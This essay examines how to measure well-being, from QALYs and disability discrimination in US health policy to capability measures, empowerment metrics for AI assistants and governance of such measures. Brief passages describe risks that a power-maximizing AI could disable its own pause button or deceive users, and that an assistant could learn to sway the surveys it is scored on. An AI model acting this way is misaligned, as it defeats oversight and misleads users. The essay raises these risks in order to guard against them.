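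| Measure | Ten more years for a person in full health | Ten more years for a paralysed person | Curing paralysis for ten years | Extra credit when a life-saving treatment also prevents paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALY, weight 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| QALY, weight 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| QALY, weight 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal value of life years | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Health years in total | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

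In the second and third columns of figures, the equal value measure gives the results disabled people asked for. But it gives no credit for preventing paralysis during the ten years that the treatment adds, so the dilemma returns for those years. It can also conflict with what every patient wants. Suppose dying patients can have either one more year at a weight of 0.9 or two more years in agony at 0.3, and all of them would choose the one good year. That year scores higher in QALYs, 0.9 to 0.6, but the two years in agony score higher on the equal value measure, 2 to 1. Lakdawalla and Doctor cite a proof that any ranking of policies based on the equal value principle can contradict a unanimous preference in this way.

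Health years in total does well throughout the table, but both new measures can give different totals for the same improvement, depending on whether it comes from one drug or two. If patients now live for 10 years at a quality weight of 0.5, and medicine eventually gives them 15 years at 0.8, the gain is 7 QALYs either way. On the equal value measure, a single drug that did all this would gain 5 + 10 × 0.3 = 8. If one drug extended life to 15 years and a second then improved quality in all 15, they would gain 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. On health years in total, the single drug would gain 9.5, but a drug that improved quality followed by one that extended life would gain 3 + 5 = 8.

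This isn't just untidy. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American nonprofit that estimates fair prices for drugs, uses the equal value measure alongside the QALY. ICER's *2026 Launch Price and Access Report* (2026) sets its price benchmarks at $100,000 per QALY and $150,000 per equal value life year. At $150,000, the difference of 1.5 in the example is worth $225,000 per patient, so a company could profit from choosing the order in which its drugs arrive. (In practice ICER counts an added year as about 0.85, the average health of Americans. That lowers both totals by the same amount, so the difference is still 1.5.)

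Lakdawalla and Doctor propose their own alternative, GRACE, which divides the value of each year by the value of the patient's health before the illness. In its simplest form, ten more years for someone who has always been paralysed count as 10 × 0.7/0.7, or 10, and curing the paralysis for those ten years counts as 10 × 0.3/0.7, or about 4.3. But the same ten more years count as only 7 for someone who was in full health until the illness paralysed them, so the score depends on when the paralysis began. Lakdawalla and Doctor accept that GRACE prevents discrimination only under certain conditions, which they set out.

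Another complaint applies to both the QALY and the equal value measure. *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion* notes that the equal value measure still takes its quality weights from questionnaires like the EQ-5D, which asks about problems with "usual activities" on a single day. A woman whose illness has kept her at home for years may report no problems with her usual activities, because staying home has become usual for her. Her nearly perfect score then gives her too high a quality weight, so a drug that would let her go out again appears to do almost nothing.

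None of these measures satisfies everyone. If a health service has to choose one, it seems better to give added years equal value and report changes in quality separately than to tell disabled patients that their extra years are worth 70% of other people's. Some inconsistency in prices seems worth accepting to avoid that. The service should then directly review cases like the two years in agony, where the measure conflicts with what patients would obviously choose.

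### From Oregon to Section 504

The American government first rejected a plan on these grounds in 1992. Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, to many more residents by covering fewer treatments. It ranked about 700 pairs of conditions and treatments, partly using a telephone survey that asked residents how bad various symptoms and limitations would be. The federal health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused permission because the plan "in substantial part values the life of a person with a disability less". Oregon removed the survey ratings from the ranking, and the next administration approved a revised plan in 1993.

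The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids the health secretary to use a QALY or "similar measure" as a threshold for coverage or payment in Medicare, the programme for older and disabled people. It also forbids a federally backed research institute to set a price per QALY (quoted in AAFA 2023, an asthma and allergy charity's letter to the government). In 2019 the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, recommended that Congress go further and ban QALYs from both Medicare and Medicaid. When Congress let Medicare negotiate some drug prices in 2022, it told officials not to use evidence in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as worth less.

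The broadest rule came in May 2024, under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The rule forbids them to use any measure of value that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny someone a benefit or offer it on unequal terms. The health department, HHS, declined to list which methods were legal because that depends on how they are used. A researcher may calculate QALYs to study a population's health, but a state agency may not use the results to deny treatment if the calculation discounts disabled people's added years.

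Some people asked HHS to ban discounts for quality of life as well. It refused, because measures that reward improvements in quality often help disabled people by raising the value of drugs that make their lives better. So the rule, much like the equal value measure, lets evaluators use quality weights to value improvements in quality but not to discount added years. HHS also barred them from using extra credit for quality to offset a discount on added years in a drug's score, even if the credit cancels the discount completely.

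Seventeen states sued over the 2024 rules, and for a time it looked as though all of the rules might be struck down. The *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), filed by Texas, Alaska, Florida and HHS, asked the court to strike down only the provisions on serving disabled people in the community instead of in institutions. The motion did not include the section on value assessment. The judge agreed on 23 September 2026, and DREDF, a disability rights group that opposed the settlement, confirms that the rest of the 2024 rules are unaffected. In August, HHS had also written to hospitals in Dallas about a newborn with a serious condition, reminding them that they may not base treatment decisions on the view that a disabled person's life has less value.

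A wider ban has stalled. According to Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House*, Republicans passed one through the House of Representatives on a party-line vote in February 2024, but it never became law. Its successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), would extend the ban to all federal health programmes from January 2027. Congress Docket's tracking page, *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), lists nothing after the bill's referral to committees on the day it was introduced. The bill would also require an annual report on how using QALYs "negatively impacts" people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, which assumes harm before the research has been done.

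### Who gains from a ban

Drug companies have an obvious reason to dislike QALYs, which buyers use to argue for lower prices. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care, one of the most active groups campaigning against QALYs, has received funding from PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association. But its chairman, Tony Coelho, is more than an industry spokesman. He is a former congressman with epilepsy who sponsored the Americans with Disabilities Act. Disabled people were also fighting Oregon's plan long before the Partnership existed, and the National Down Syndrome Society supports the current bill.

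On the other side, ICER gets much of its funding from a foundation that campaigns for lower drug prices. It also gets some from insurers, who save when prices fall, and some from drug companies. Neither side's funding changes the arithmetic, in which ten years at a quality weight of 0.7 count as seven quality-adjusted life years.

Funding matters more for what a ban would cover. Democrats called the 2024 bill a "Trojan horse" against cheaper drugs. Citeline's *House QALY Bill Overreach Threatens Medicare Price Negotiation Program, Democrats Warn* describes their fear that a vague ban on "similar measures" could stop Medicare from using other evidence of cost-effectiveness to negotiate. But a narrow ban is easy to evade. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023) worried that if the law banned only the QALY by name, agencies would switch to a similar method with the same effects. Wording broad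 enough to prevent that might also protect high prices. HHS's rule handles this better than the bills do because it identifies the wrong as discounting a disabled person's added years and still allows other comparisons of cost and benefit.

Banning QALYs also doesn't end rationing. ICER found that Americans filled only 36% of prescriptions for newly launched drugs within 30 days. In Medicare, insurers rejected 58% because they didn't cover the drug. ICER would like its own prices to solve this, but the figures don't show that they would. Still, disabled patients can be harmed just as much when an insurer refuses to pay without publishing a formula that anyone could challenge.

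### When an assistant scores or advises disabled users

The federal rule already covers some AI tools. *Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to measures that an organisation uses "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so a hospital that takes federal money can't avoid the rule by licensing a program that does the discounting. One state's attorney general feared that the section might accidentally protect discriminatory algorithms and AI tools that it doesn't mention, and HHS confirmed that complying with the section doesn't excuse breaking the other rules. A company that only sells a chatbot to the public probably falls outside these rules.

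Such a company rarely decides who gets ten more years of life, so the objection about life extension matters less to it. It can still treat disabled users badly if it scores how well off its users are instead of how much the assistant helps them. Suppose 900 users have an average quality weight of 0.95 and 100 disabled users have an average of 0.70, which makes the overall average 0.925. An update then makes the assistant hard to use with a screen reader, and half of the disabled users leave. The average rises to 0.937, so a team that watched only that number would mistake the update for an improvement. Measuring each person's change, including the people who left, avoids this mistake, though a question about "usual activities" could still miss someone who had been doing less and less for years.

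The objection about outsiders' guesses applies here almost unchanged. If all the raters comparing two replies to a blind user are sighted, they may prefer a sympathetic reply to one that answers the question. Models can make similar misjudgements. For the 2025 paper *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Mahika Phutane and colleagues asked AI models and 190 people to rate 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people. The models rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did, and the models' explanations often came across as judgmental. Companies have since replaced those models, and rating comments isn't the same as giving advice, but the test is cheap enough that a company could repeat it with every release.

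In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated the exchange rates that the choices implied, which is roughly what health economists do with the person trade-off. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. Researchers could use the same method to compare how models value the lives of disabled and non-disabled people, though forced choices between strangers may reveal little about how a model talks to a user.

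Under the Section 504 rules, HHS says, a doctor may tell a patient with dementia and cancer that chemotherapy would add little time and have unpleasant side effects, and the patient may decline it. The doctor may not press the patient to decline because of the dementia, or withhold options on the assumption that life with dementia isn't worth extending. An assistant can make the same distinction when it gives advice. If a man who was paralysed last month asks whether his life is over, it can tell him that people usually imagine paralysis as worse than those who live with it report, that many paralysed people call their lives good, and that their satisfaction often stays somewhat lower than before. Leaving out the last point would be kind in the moment, but he may be making plans based on the answer.

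An assistant also has to avoid attributing every problem to a user's disability. HHS describes a 25-year-old woman with a developmental disability who became poorly responsive and was sent to a hospice. A relative then mentioned that her behaviour had changed suddenly, and after a second opinion, surgeons repaired a shunt in her brain. She enjoyed many more years of life. The doctors' group that reported the case suspected that someone had made a mistaken assumption about what her life was normally like. An assistant that knows a user only from a diagnosis and a few messages could easily make the same mistake, so it should ask what is normal for that person before deciding whether anything is wrong.

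## Would it be better to measure what people are able to do and be?

A ramp can let a wheelchair user into the library or a friend's flat without changing their income or their mood. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", Amartya Sen argued that the usual measures of how well off people are can miss changes like this. He proposed looking at what people are able to do and be.

### What money and satisfaction leave out

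Suppose two people have the same income, but one of them is disabled. They are equally well off if we measure only their resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains why the disabled person may still be worse off. Many places are inaccessible to them, and they have to spend part of their income on a wheelchair before they can go anywhere.

A satisfaction survey might pick this up only if the disabled person were unhappy. Sen imagined one with a jolly disposition who is as satisfied as anyone else. Judged by satisfaction, he needs no help, though he still can't get into the library. If his able-bodied neighbour is hard to please, a government that wanted to equalize satisfaction would give the money to the neighbour.

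Sen's alternative distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as eating well or having friends. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives the example of Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. Gandhi's functioning was the same as a starving famine victim's in that both were undernourished, but he could have eaten, so he had a capability the victim lacked.

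Being allowed to do something isn't enough to give a person a real opportunity to do it. Someone with the right to vote can't vote in practice if the polling station is 200 kilometres away and they have no car. Sen uses the term "conversion factors" for whatever determines how much a person can get out of a resource. A bicycle gives a woman mobility only if she can ride it, her neighbours tolerate women cycling, and the roads are decent.

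An AI assistant is a resource in the same sense. Two tenants can pay for the same subscription and ask the same question about an eviction notice. The one who reads well, can tell when an answer looks wrong, and can take an afternoon off for the hearing will benefit far more from the assistant.

Opportunities also have to be compatible. A poor single parent may be able to take a job with a long commute or look after the children properly, but not both. Someone who checked each opportunity separately would overestimate this parent's freedom.

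### Who writes the list?

Anyone who wants to measure capabilities has to decide which ones count. Choosing between two equally good washing liquids is a capability too, and hardly anyone would include it. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten that she thinks every society owes its citizens:

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health, including food and shelter.
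3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from violence, and having choices about sex and children.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, with an education that develops them.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear and anxiety blighting one's development.
6. Practical reason: forming a view of what is good and thinking critically about one's plans.
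7. Affiliation: living with and caring about others, who treat one as an equal.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, through politics, property and work.

Nussbaum wants governments to bring everyone up to a minimum level of all ten capabilities on her list, and she denies that more of one can make up for too little of another. She leaves the list open to revision and words it loosely so that each country can fill in the details.

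Sen accepts lists of capabilities and has written several, but he objects to a final list that theorists choose without public discussion. Leaving a capability off a permanent list gives it a weight of zero for every purpose and for all time, whereas the right list depends partly on its purpose and partly on circumstances. When Sen helped to design the United Nations' Human Development Index, he needed a very short list that researchers could calculate from the statistics available. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic schooling and health and not worry about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Sen now thinks that access to the web matters to all Indians.

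Nussbaum replies that "more freedom" is useless as a goal until someone says which freedoms. Some are trivial, and others are bad, such as an employer's freedom to refuse to hire women. Asking people how much they would pay for each freedom wouldn't show which ones matter, because some motorcyclists would pay more to ride without a helmet than many citizens would pay to vote. Sen answered in a public discussion in 2001 that freedom is always good in itself but people can use it badly, as when a man uses his strength to beat a woman. That answer doesn't work for the freedom to discriminate, which is unjust however an employer uses it.

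Much of this disagreement is about authority. Nussbaum thinks a good philosophical argument can justify telling a country that it should educate girls, even if its people disagree, though she wouldn't normally force it to. Sen wants the people affected to choose the capabilities and their weights. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) finds Nussbaum's position ambiguous because she presents the list both as a set of moral principles and as something that people with different outlooks could all endorse. If the principles are true whether or not people endorse them, it is unclear how much endorsement matters.

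Neither Nussbaum nor Sen proposes that a company write the list of capabilities, but a company could misuse either view. It could adopt Nussbaum's ten headings and fill in the details itself, for example by counting an evening with its chatbot as affiliation. Or it could cite Sen's view that each purpose needs its own list, write one, and describe a survey of its subscribers as public discussion. Sen never explains in detail how a public should choose, which makes the second misuse easier. But he insists that people make their valuations openly so that others can challenge them, which rules out a private list.

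### Five questions about a life

Health economists have turned the approach into a questionnaire for adults, ICECAP-A. According to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, the questionnaire's designers interviewed 36 members of the British public about what mattered in their lives, then 18 more about the wording. They chose five attributes: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Respondents choose one of four levels for each attribute. For stability, the levels range from being unable to feel settled and secure in any area of life to being able to feel that way in all areas.

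To find out how much each level matters, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, showed 413 British adults a series of imaginary lives. One life might combine a lot of independence with very little love and support. People picked the best and worst thing about each life. The researchers estimated the weights from these choices and scaled them so that full capability scores 1 and no capability scores 0.

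| | Level 1 (none) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Attachment | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyment | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

A person's score is the sum of one number from each row. If the late-night user answers 2 for stability and 3 for everything else, the score is 0.76. If they come to feel secure in many areas of life instead of a few, it rises to 0.85. Improvements at low levels raise the score more than improvements at high levels. Going from no love and support to a little adds 0.12, while going from level 3 to level 4 on the same row adds 0.04.

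ICECAP-A would probably pick up the loss of the late-night user's closest friend in its attachment score, whereas the EQ-5D covers only health. Flynn and colleagues give the example of an older person who gets a wheelchair. The person is no healthier but much more independent, and ICECAP-A can register that change. *#KindnessbyPost*, an evaluation of a project to reduce loneliness, used ICECAP-A because most of the participants weren't ill. The same reasoning applies to most people who use an AI assistant.

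Health questionnaires can also fail to record improvements in people who already give the best possible answers. In *Capability versus health*, Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave the EQ-5D and ICECAP-O, the capability questionnaire for older people, to 222 older Chinese patients with a disease of the bones and joints. Many gave the best possible answers to parts of the EQ-5D, but this didn't happen with ICECAP-O.

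Researchers can multiply an ICECAP-A score by time to get years of full capability. They can also count years of sufficient capability, where level 3 on all five questions is enough and higher levels add nothing. *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes* describes a trial with lonely and isolated people that reports both measures alongside QALYs. The late-night user would reach the sufficient level by moving up one step on stability.

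ICECAP-A has some of the weaknesses of other questionnaires. People answer for themselves, so someone who has stopped expecting much may say they can have all the friendship they want. It is doubtful whether anyone can separate being *able* to feel secure from feeling secure. The questions also change in translation. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* reports that the Chinese version replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness". No Chinese weights were available, so the study used the British ones and scored Chinese parents' answers about kindness by how much British adults value love and friendship.

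The weights also depend on who supplies them. Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier people gave more weight to stability and autonomy and less to attachment, but could not establish whether loneliness causes this. A company with many lonely users could reasonably argue for using its own users' weights, but friendship would then count for less in judging a product that might be replacing it.

### Does the approach still rank bodies?

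Philosophers of disability have often liked the capability approach because it doesn't attribute every limitation to a person's body. It also gives a reason to help a disabled person who is content, and that reason doesn't depend on their being secretly miserable.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge objected in 2002 that the capability approach still has to treat some people's bodies as inferior. It has to justify helping blind people by saying that they can do less with the same share of resources. Someone who argues from resources can instead say that blind and sighted people are merely different, and that a society built for sighted people has given blind people less than their share.

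Nussbaum's threshold makes the problem more acute. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she discusses the philosopher Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. Nussbaum says if we could cure her condition and bring her up to the threshold, we should. Critics reply that this judges Sesha's life by a standard of human functioning that has little to do with how she lives. Nussbaum keeps a single list for everyone because a separate list for disabled people would give governments an excuse to offer them less.

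Pogge's objection seems weaker against a list of capabilities than against a total score. Saying that a blind woman can't read the notices at a station doesn't rank her life below anyone else's. But ICECAP-A adds its five attributes into one number, and multiplying that number by time raises the same objection as QALYs do, because extra years count for less for people with lower scores.

### Rewarding an assistant for giving people options

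In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari apply Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to AI. On their account, an AI system gives someone meaningful benefit or assistance if it makes them better able to advance their own life plans and well-being while upholding their fundamental rights. They contrast this with unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. An assistant that calmed the late-night user with a false reassurance would have deceived them, even if they then slept and were able to do well at work the next day.

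This addition matters because measuring capabilities alone doesn't show whether people are treated fairly. Sen points out that women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care. Someone who wanted only to equalize people's capability for a long life might therefore give women less medical attention, which would be unfair.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, think an account like London and Heidari's is hard to build into a machine. Someone would have to compile the list of capabilities, and the machine would have to understand what they mean. A different line of research avoids this by counting options. It started with a 2005 definition of "empowerment" by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv:

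E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action a person takes and S is the state of the world that results. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is how much, in bits, you learn about the result from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. A person with four buttons has 2 bits of empowerment if each button reliably opens a different door, and none if each button opens a door at random.

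Empowerment is hard to compute outside toy examples, and it ignores people's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham replace it with a measure of how many goals someone could actually reach. For each goal *g* that the person might have, the machine estimates the probability V(*g*) that they would achieve it if they tried, allowing for what they know, their errors and what other people do. The person's power, in bits, is

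W = log₂ Σ V(*g*)^ζ

with ζ set to 2 in their experiment. An exponent above 1 makes reliable options count for more. Two outcomes that someone can bring about for certain give 1 bit, while four that each work half the time give log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0.

Suppose the late-night user's evening could end in four ways: they ask the other person directly, call a friend, go to sleep, or end the relationship. If they tried any one of these, they would manage it with a probability of 0.5, so their power is 0 bits. The assistant then helps them work out what to ask, which raises the probability that they could ask directly to 0.9. The sum of the squared probabilities rises from 1 to 0.81 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.56, and their power rises to 0.64 bits. The assistant doesn't need to know which of the four they want, but it would score the same if it had instead made ending the relationship easier by the same amount.

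More options can also leave people with less power. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes when they have more options, and calculate that the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably the person chooses. With β and ζ both at 2, the best number is about six, which gives 1.09 bits of power, while twenty options would give only 0.65. This answers the objection that such a machine would give people too many choices, but it doesn't help with choices that are trivial or bad, because a system that avoids judging goals has no basis for ranking the vote above a choice of washing liquids.

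In the experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a simulated human who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, and its reward depended only on the human's power. In all five training runs, it learnt to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that, at least in a small simulation with no real people, a robot rewarded this way can learn to help without guessing what the human wants.

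Heitzig and Potham judge what happens to several people by giving each person's sum X a value of −1/X. Someone with a single yes-or-no choice has an X of 2, so taking the choice away lowers the value by 0.5. Giving new options to one other person who already has at least that much power can never make up for this loss, but giving them to two such people can. If each goes from two options to eight, they gain 0.375 each, or 0.75 together. An assistant with millions of users could therefore sacrifice a few of them for small gains to the rest.

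Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other side effects. A system that maximizes human power might disable its own pause button if it calculated that it was very helpful. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them less effective. For example, it could easily tell the late-night user that the other person is keen, if confidence would help the user act. They suggest adding a penalty for this sort of lie, which would in effect restore some of London and Heidari's conditions.

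Other researchers have begun to train language models this way. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a test, 18 people preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. A company that measured engagement would see fewer suggestions as a loss. But the study looked only at people programming with the assistant, so it can't show whether anyone became a better programmer.

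### With the assistant and without it

Strictly, a subscription to an assistant is only a resource, like the bicycle, but a company could easily treat access to its own product as a capability. Sen himself counts access to the web as one. Someone with an assistant can draft a contract or read a letter in Polish that they couldn't have managed alone, which is a real gain. But if the company only measures what people can do with the assistant running, having it will nearly always look like a gain, and losing it will always look like a loss. The company should measure both what a person can do with the assistant and what they could do if it went away.

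How well people do with an assistant and what they can do without it can move in opposite directions. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that nobody could use AI for. Another group had a version that gave hints instead of answers. They did 127% better than the students without AI on the practice problems and about as well as them on the exam. The assistant's design mattered a good deal, but even the better design didn't improve what students could do alone.

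Experienced professionals may lose skills too. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop, such as a change in which patients the doctors examined without the tool.

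Not every skill is worth keeping, and most people don't mind being unable to work out a square root by hand. It would be absurd to judge a wheelchair user's mobility without the wheelchair, or to ignore what a blind person can do with an assistant that describes photographs. The case for keeping a skill depends on whether the support will still be there when the person needs it, and whether they have reason to want the skill themselves. A wheelchair belongs to its user, but the company that runs an assistant can raise its price, change its behaviour overnight or retire the model.

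Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging dependence by having the system assume that it might start acting at random, or even against the person. Suppose an assistant could either do a task for someone or teach them to do it. If it does the task, the person succeeds 90% of the time while they have the assistant and 30% of the time if they lose it. If it teaches them, the rates are 80% and 70%. With a 5% chance of losing the assistant, doing the task is better, at 87% against 79.5%. Teaching is better only when that chance is above 20%. Whoever runs the assistant would set that number, and a company confident in its own product would tend to set it low.

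Measuring the ability to manage without an assistant would require several things that companies don't normally do:

- Someone has to decide which skills users have reason to keep, preferably by asking them.
- Researchers have to test people before they start, then again weeks or months later with the assistant switched off.
- They should randomly assign people to different versions, or to no assistant, because people who seek help may already be losing confidence.
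- They have to test the people who quit as well.

A questionnaire about confidence can't replace the test. Anthropic recorded a fall in young people's sense of their own capabilities, but that could reflect lost skill, a new job or higher standards. Testing everybody with the assistant available, as an employer might when hiring, wouldn't help either.

There is no exam for the late-night user, but researchers could show them an ambiguous message, without the assistant, and ask what it does and doesn't establish and what they would do next. They could also check over the next two weeks how long such messages kept the user from sleeping or working. It would be worth knowing if someone who had used one version of the assistant could put the phone down after ten minutes, while someone similar who had used another was still rereading the message at two in the morning. The scoring would involve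 judgment, since doing nothing is sometimes the sensible response.

### When people don't take the opportunity

The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that people are free not to use a capability. Nussbaum mentions the Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but support everyone's right to vote. They can accept voting as a capability, though compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. Similarly, the late-night user could become able to ask the other person directly, decide not to, and score no worse on the measure.

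Capabilities are hard to measure because outsiders can usually see only what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities. A company might therefore count how many users raised the subject with the other person. Training would then reward the assistant for pressing users to raise it, overriding the choice that the measure was supposed to respect.

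Sen's idea of a "refined" functioning helps a little. It describes what a person does together with the alternatives they had, so fasting is choosing to starve when one could eat. A researcher could ask users who stayed silent whether they could have spoken up, and what would have happened if they had. For people who can't make such choices, such as young children or someone with advanced dementia, what matters is whether they are actually fed and safe.

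Another safeguard is to let users choose the goal. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance users have consented to from goals someone else sets for them. They would let some people authorize an assistant to hold them to their longer-term aims, and let others keep one that simply follows instructions. This works best if users can change their minds and the company doesn't preselect the aims.

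It is harder to decide what to do when capabilities conflict. Suppose a companion app raises someone's enjoyment from level 2 to level 4, but their attachment falls from 3 to 2 because they see less of their friends. Under the British weights, the gain in enjoyment adds 0.112 and the loss of attachment subtracts 0.093, so the app counts as a slight improvement to their life. Nussbaum would say that no amount of enjoyment makes up for falling below the minimum level of affiliation. Adding scores also can't capture how capabilities depend on one another. For example, someone with nothing to eat gets little from their freedom to travel.

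A company could publish users' scores on the five attributes separately and refuse to release any version that pushes users below a minimum on one of them. If the minimum for attachment were level 3, the company couldn't release the companion app, because more enjoyment would not make up for the loss of friends. But somebody would still have to choose the minimum, and a company that chose level 2 could release the app.

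### The five tests

Outsiders can compute an ICECAP-A score because the questions and weights are public. Independent researchers could also test what people can do without the assistant, as Bastani and colleagues did. They would find it much harder to check a power metric inside a company's system. Anyone can read the formula, but the probabilities come from the company's model of its users.

The setter's discretion varies just as widely. A company that used ICECAP-A would have to accept other people's list and weights, though it could still choose whom to ask. If it wrote its own list of capabilities, it would have almost as much freedom as it has with informed preferences. For example, its decision about whether people may use the assistant during a skills test could be enough to reverse the result.

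An assistant could raise people's ICECAP-A scores by persuading them that they are more independent than they are. Asking others about them would help detect this, and *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* compares several people's answers about the same person. It is much harder to raise skills test scores through persuasion, because people have to solve the problems themselves, but the assistant could still coach them only on what the test covers.

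Testing people without the assistant can show that even those who use it every day would be better off using it less. The company would compare their results with those of similar people who use it less or who use a version that does less for them. Tests taken only with the assistant running can't show this.

Users can choose their answers to ICECAP-A questions but can't change the weights. A skills test should give them more say, because someone who never wanted to write their own code loses nothing that matters to them by forgetting how. The late-night user should be able to tell the company to stop counting whether they can draft a tactful message unaided, and to start counting whether they can get through an evening without asking anyone what the last message meant.

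## Who should set the measure?

The late-night user can ask a company to count one skill instead of another, but the company doesn't have to agree. Advisers, users, the public and governments could each take over part of the company's authority to set the measure, and some have tried.

### Five powers

People talk about setting a measure as though it were one decision. It involves at least five powers, which different people can hold.

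| Power | What the holder decides about the late-night user | How the holder could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the measure | Whether success means feeling calm, sleeping or trusting one's own judgement | Leave out whatever the product damages |
| Collecting the data | Whom to ask, and when | Ask only the people who stayed |
| Training on it | How the assistant learns from the answers | Let the assistant learn to influence the answers |
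| Auditing it | Whether the published score is correct | Overlook errors that suit whoever pays for the audit |
| Changing it | When the measure needs replacing | Drop a question that gives bad results |

A company can hardly hand over the training of its model, because nobody else can adjust it, but outside bodies could hold the other four powers. In England, for example, drug companies run trials, but NICE chooses the scale on which it judges the results.

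Splitting the powers does little good if one holder depends on another. Researchers who analyse a company's data still rely on the company to collect it properly. In 2021 Facebook apologized to outside researchers because a dataset it had given them left out about half of its American users. The omission seems to have been a mistake, but some of the researchers had already spent months on the data.

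Auditors have a similar problem when the company they check is also their client. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this in an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A loneliness score is harder to check than a factory's emissions, so an auditor of well-being measures would probably have even more room to please a client.

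Anyone who can change a definition at will controls it, even if someone else wrote it. But a company sometimes has to act quickly. If it discovers that its assistant has learnt to influence a survey, it should stop training on the survey that day rather than wait for a consultation. The company could be allowed to suspend a measure immediately but not to replace it on its own.

### The company and its experts

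A company has some good claims to set its own measure. It knows what its assistant can do, sees problems first and can fix them within days. People will also blame and sue the company if the assistant harms someone. But it profits from some answers more than others. Companies often respond to this objection by appointing independent experts.

In September 2025, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that a new council would help it "define and measure well-being". Six weeks later, it named the members in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). They include researchers on depression, children's development and young people's use of media. OpenAI said some of their first discussions were about what well-being is. Both announcements made clear that OpenAI would make the decisions, with the council as an adviser.

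Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says he hadn't warned his staff. He defended the plan by writing that "we are not the elected moral police of the world". According to the *Journal*, he also suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

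OpenAI briefed the council on its planned adult mode in January 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that all eight members opposed it. They warned that people could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to use the adult mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

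Data supported the worry about children. OpenAI's age-detection system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would have let about 12 million of them through as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that none would ever be foolproof.

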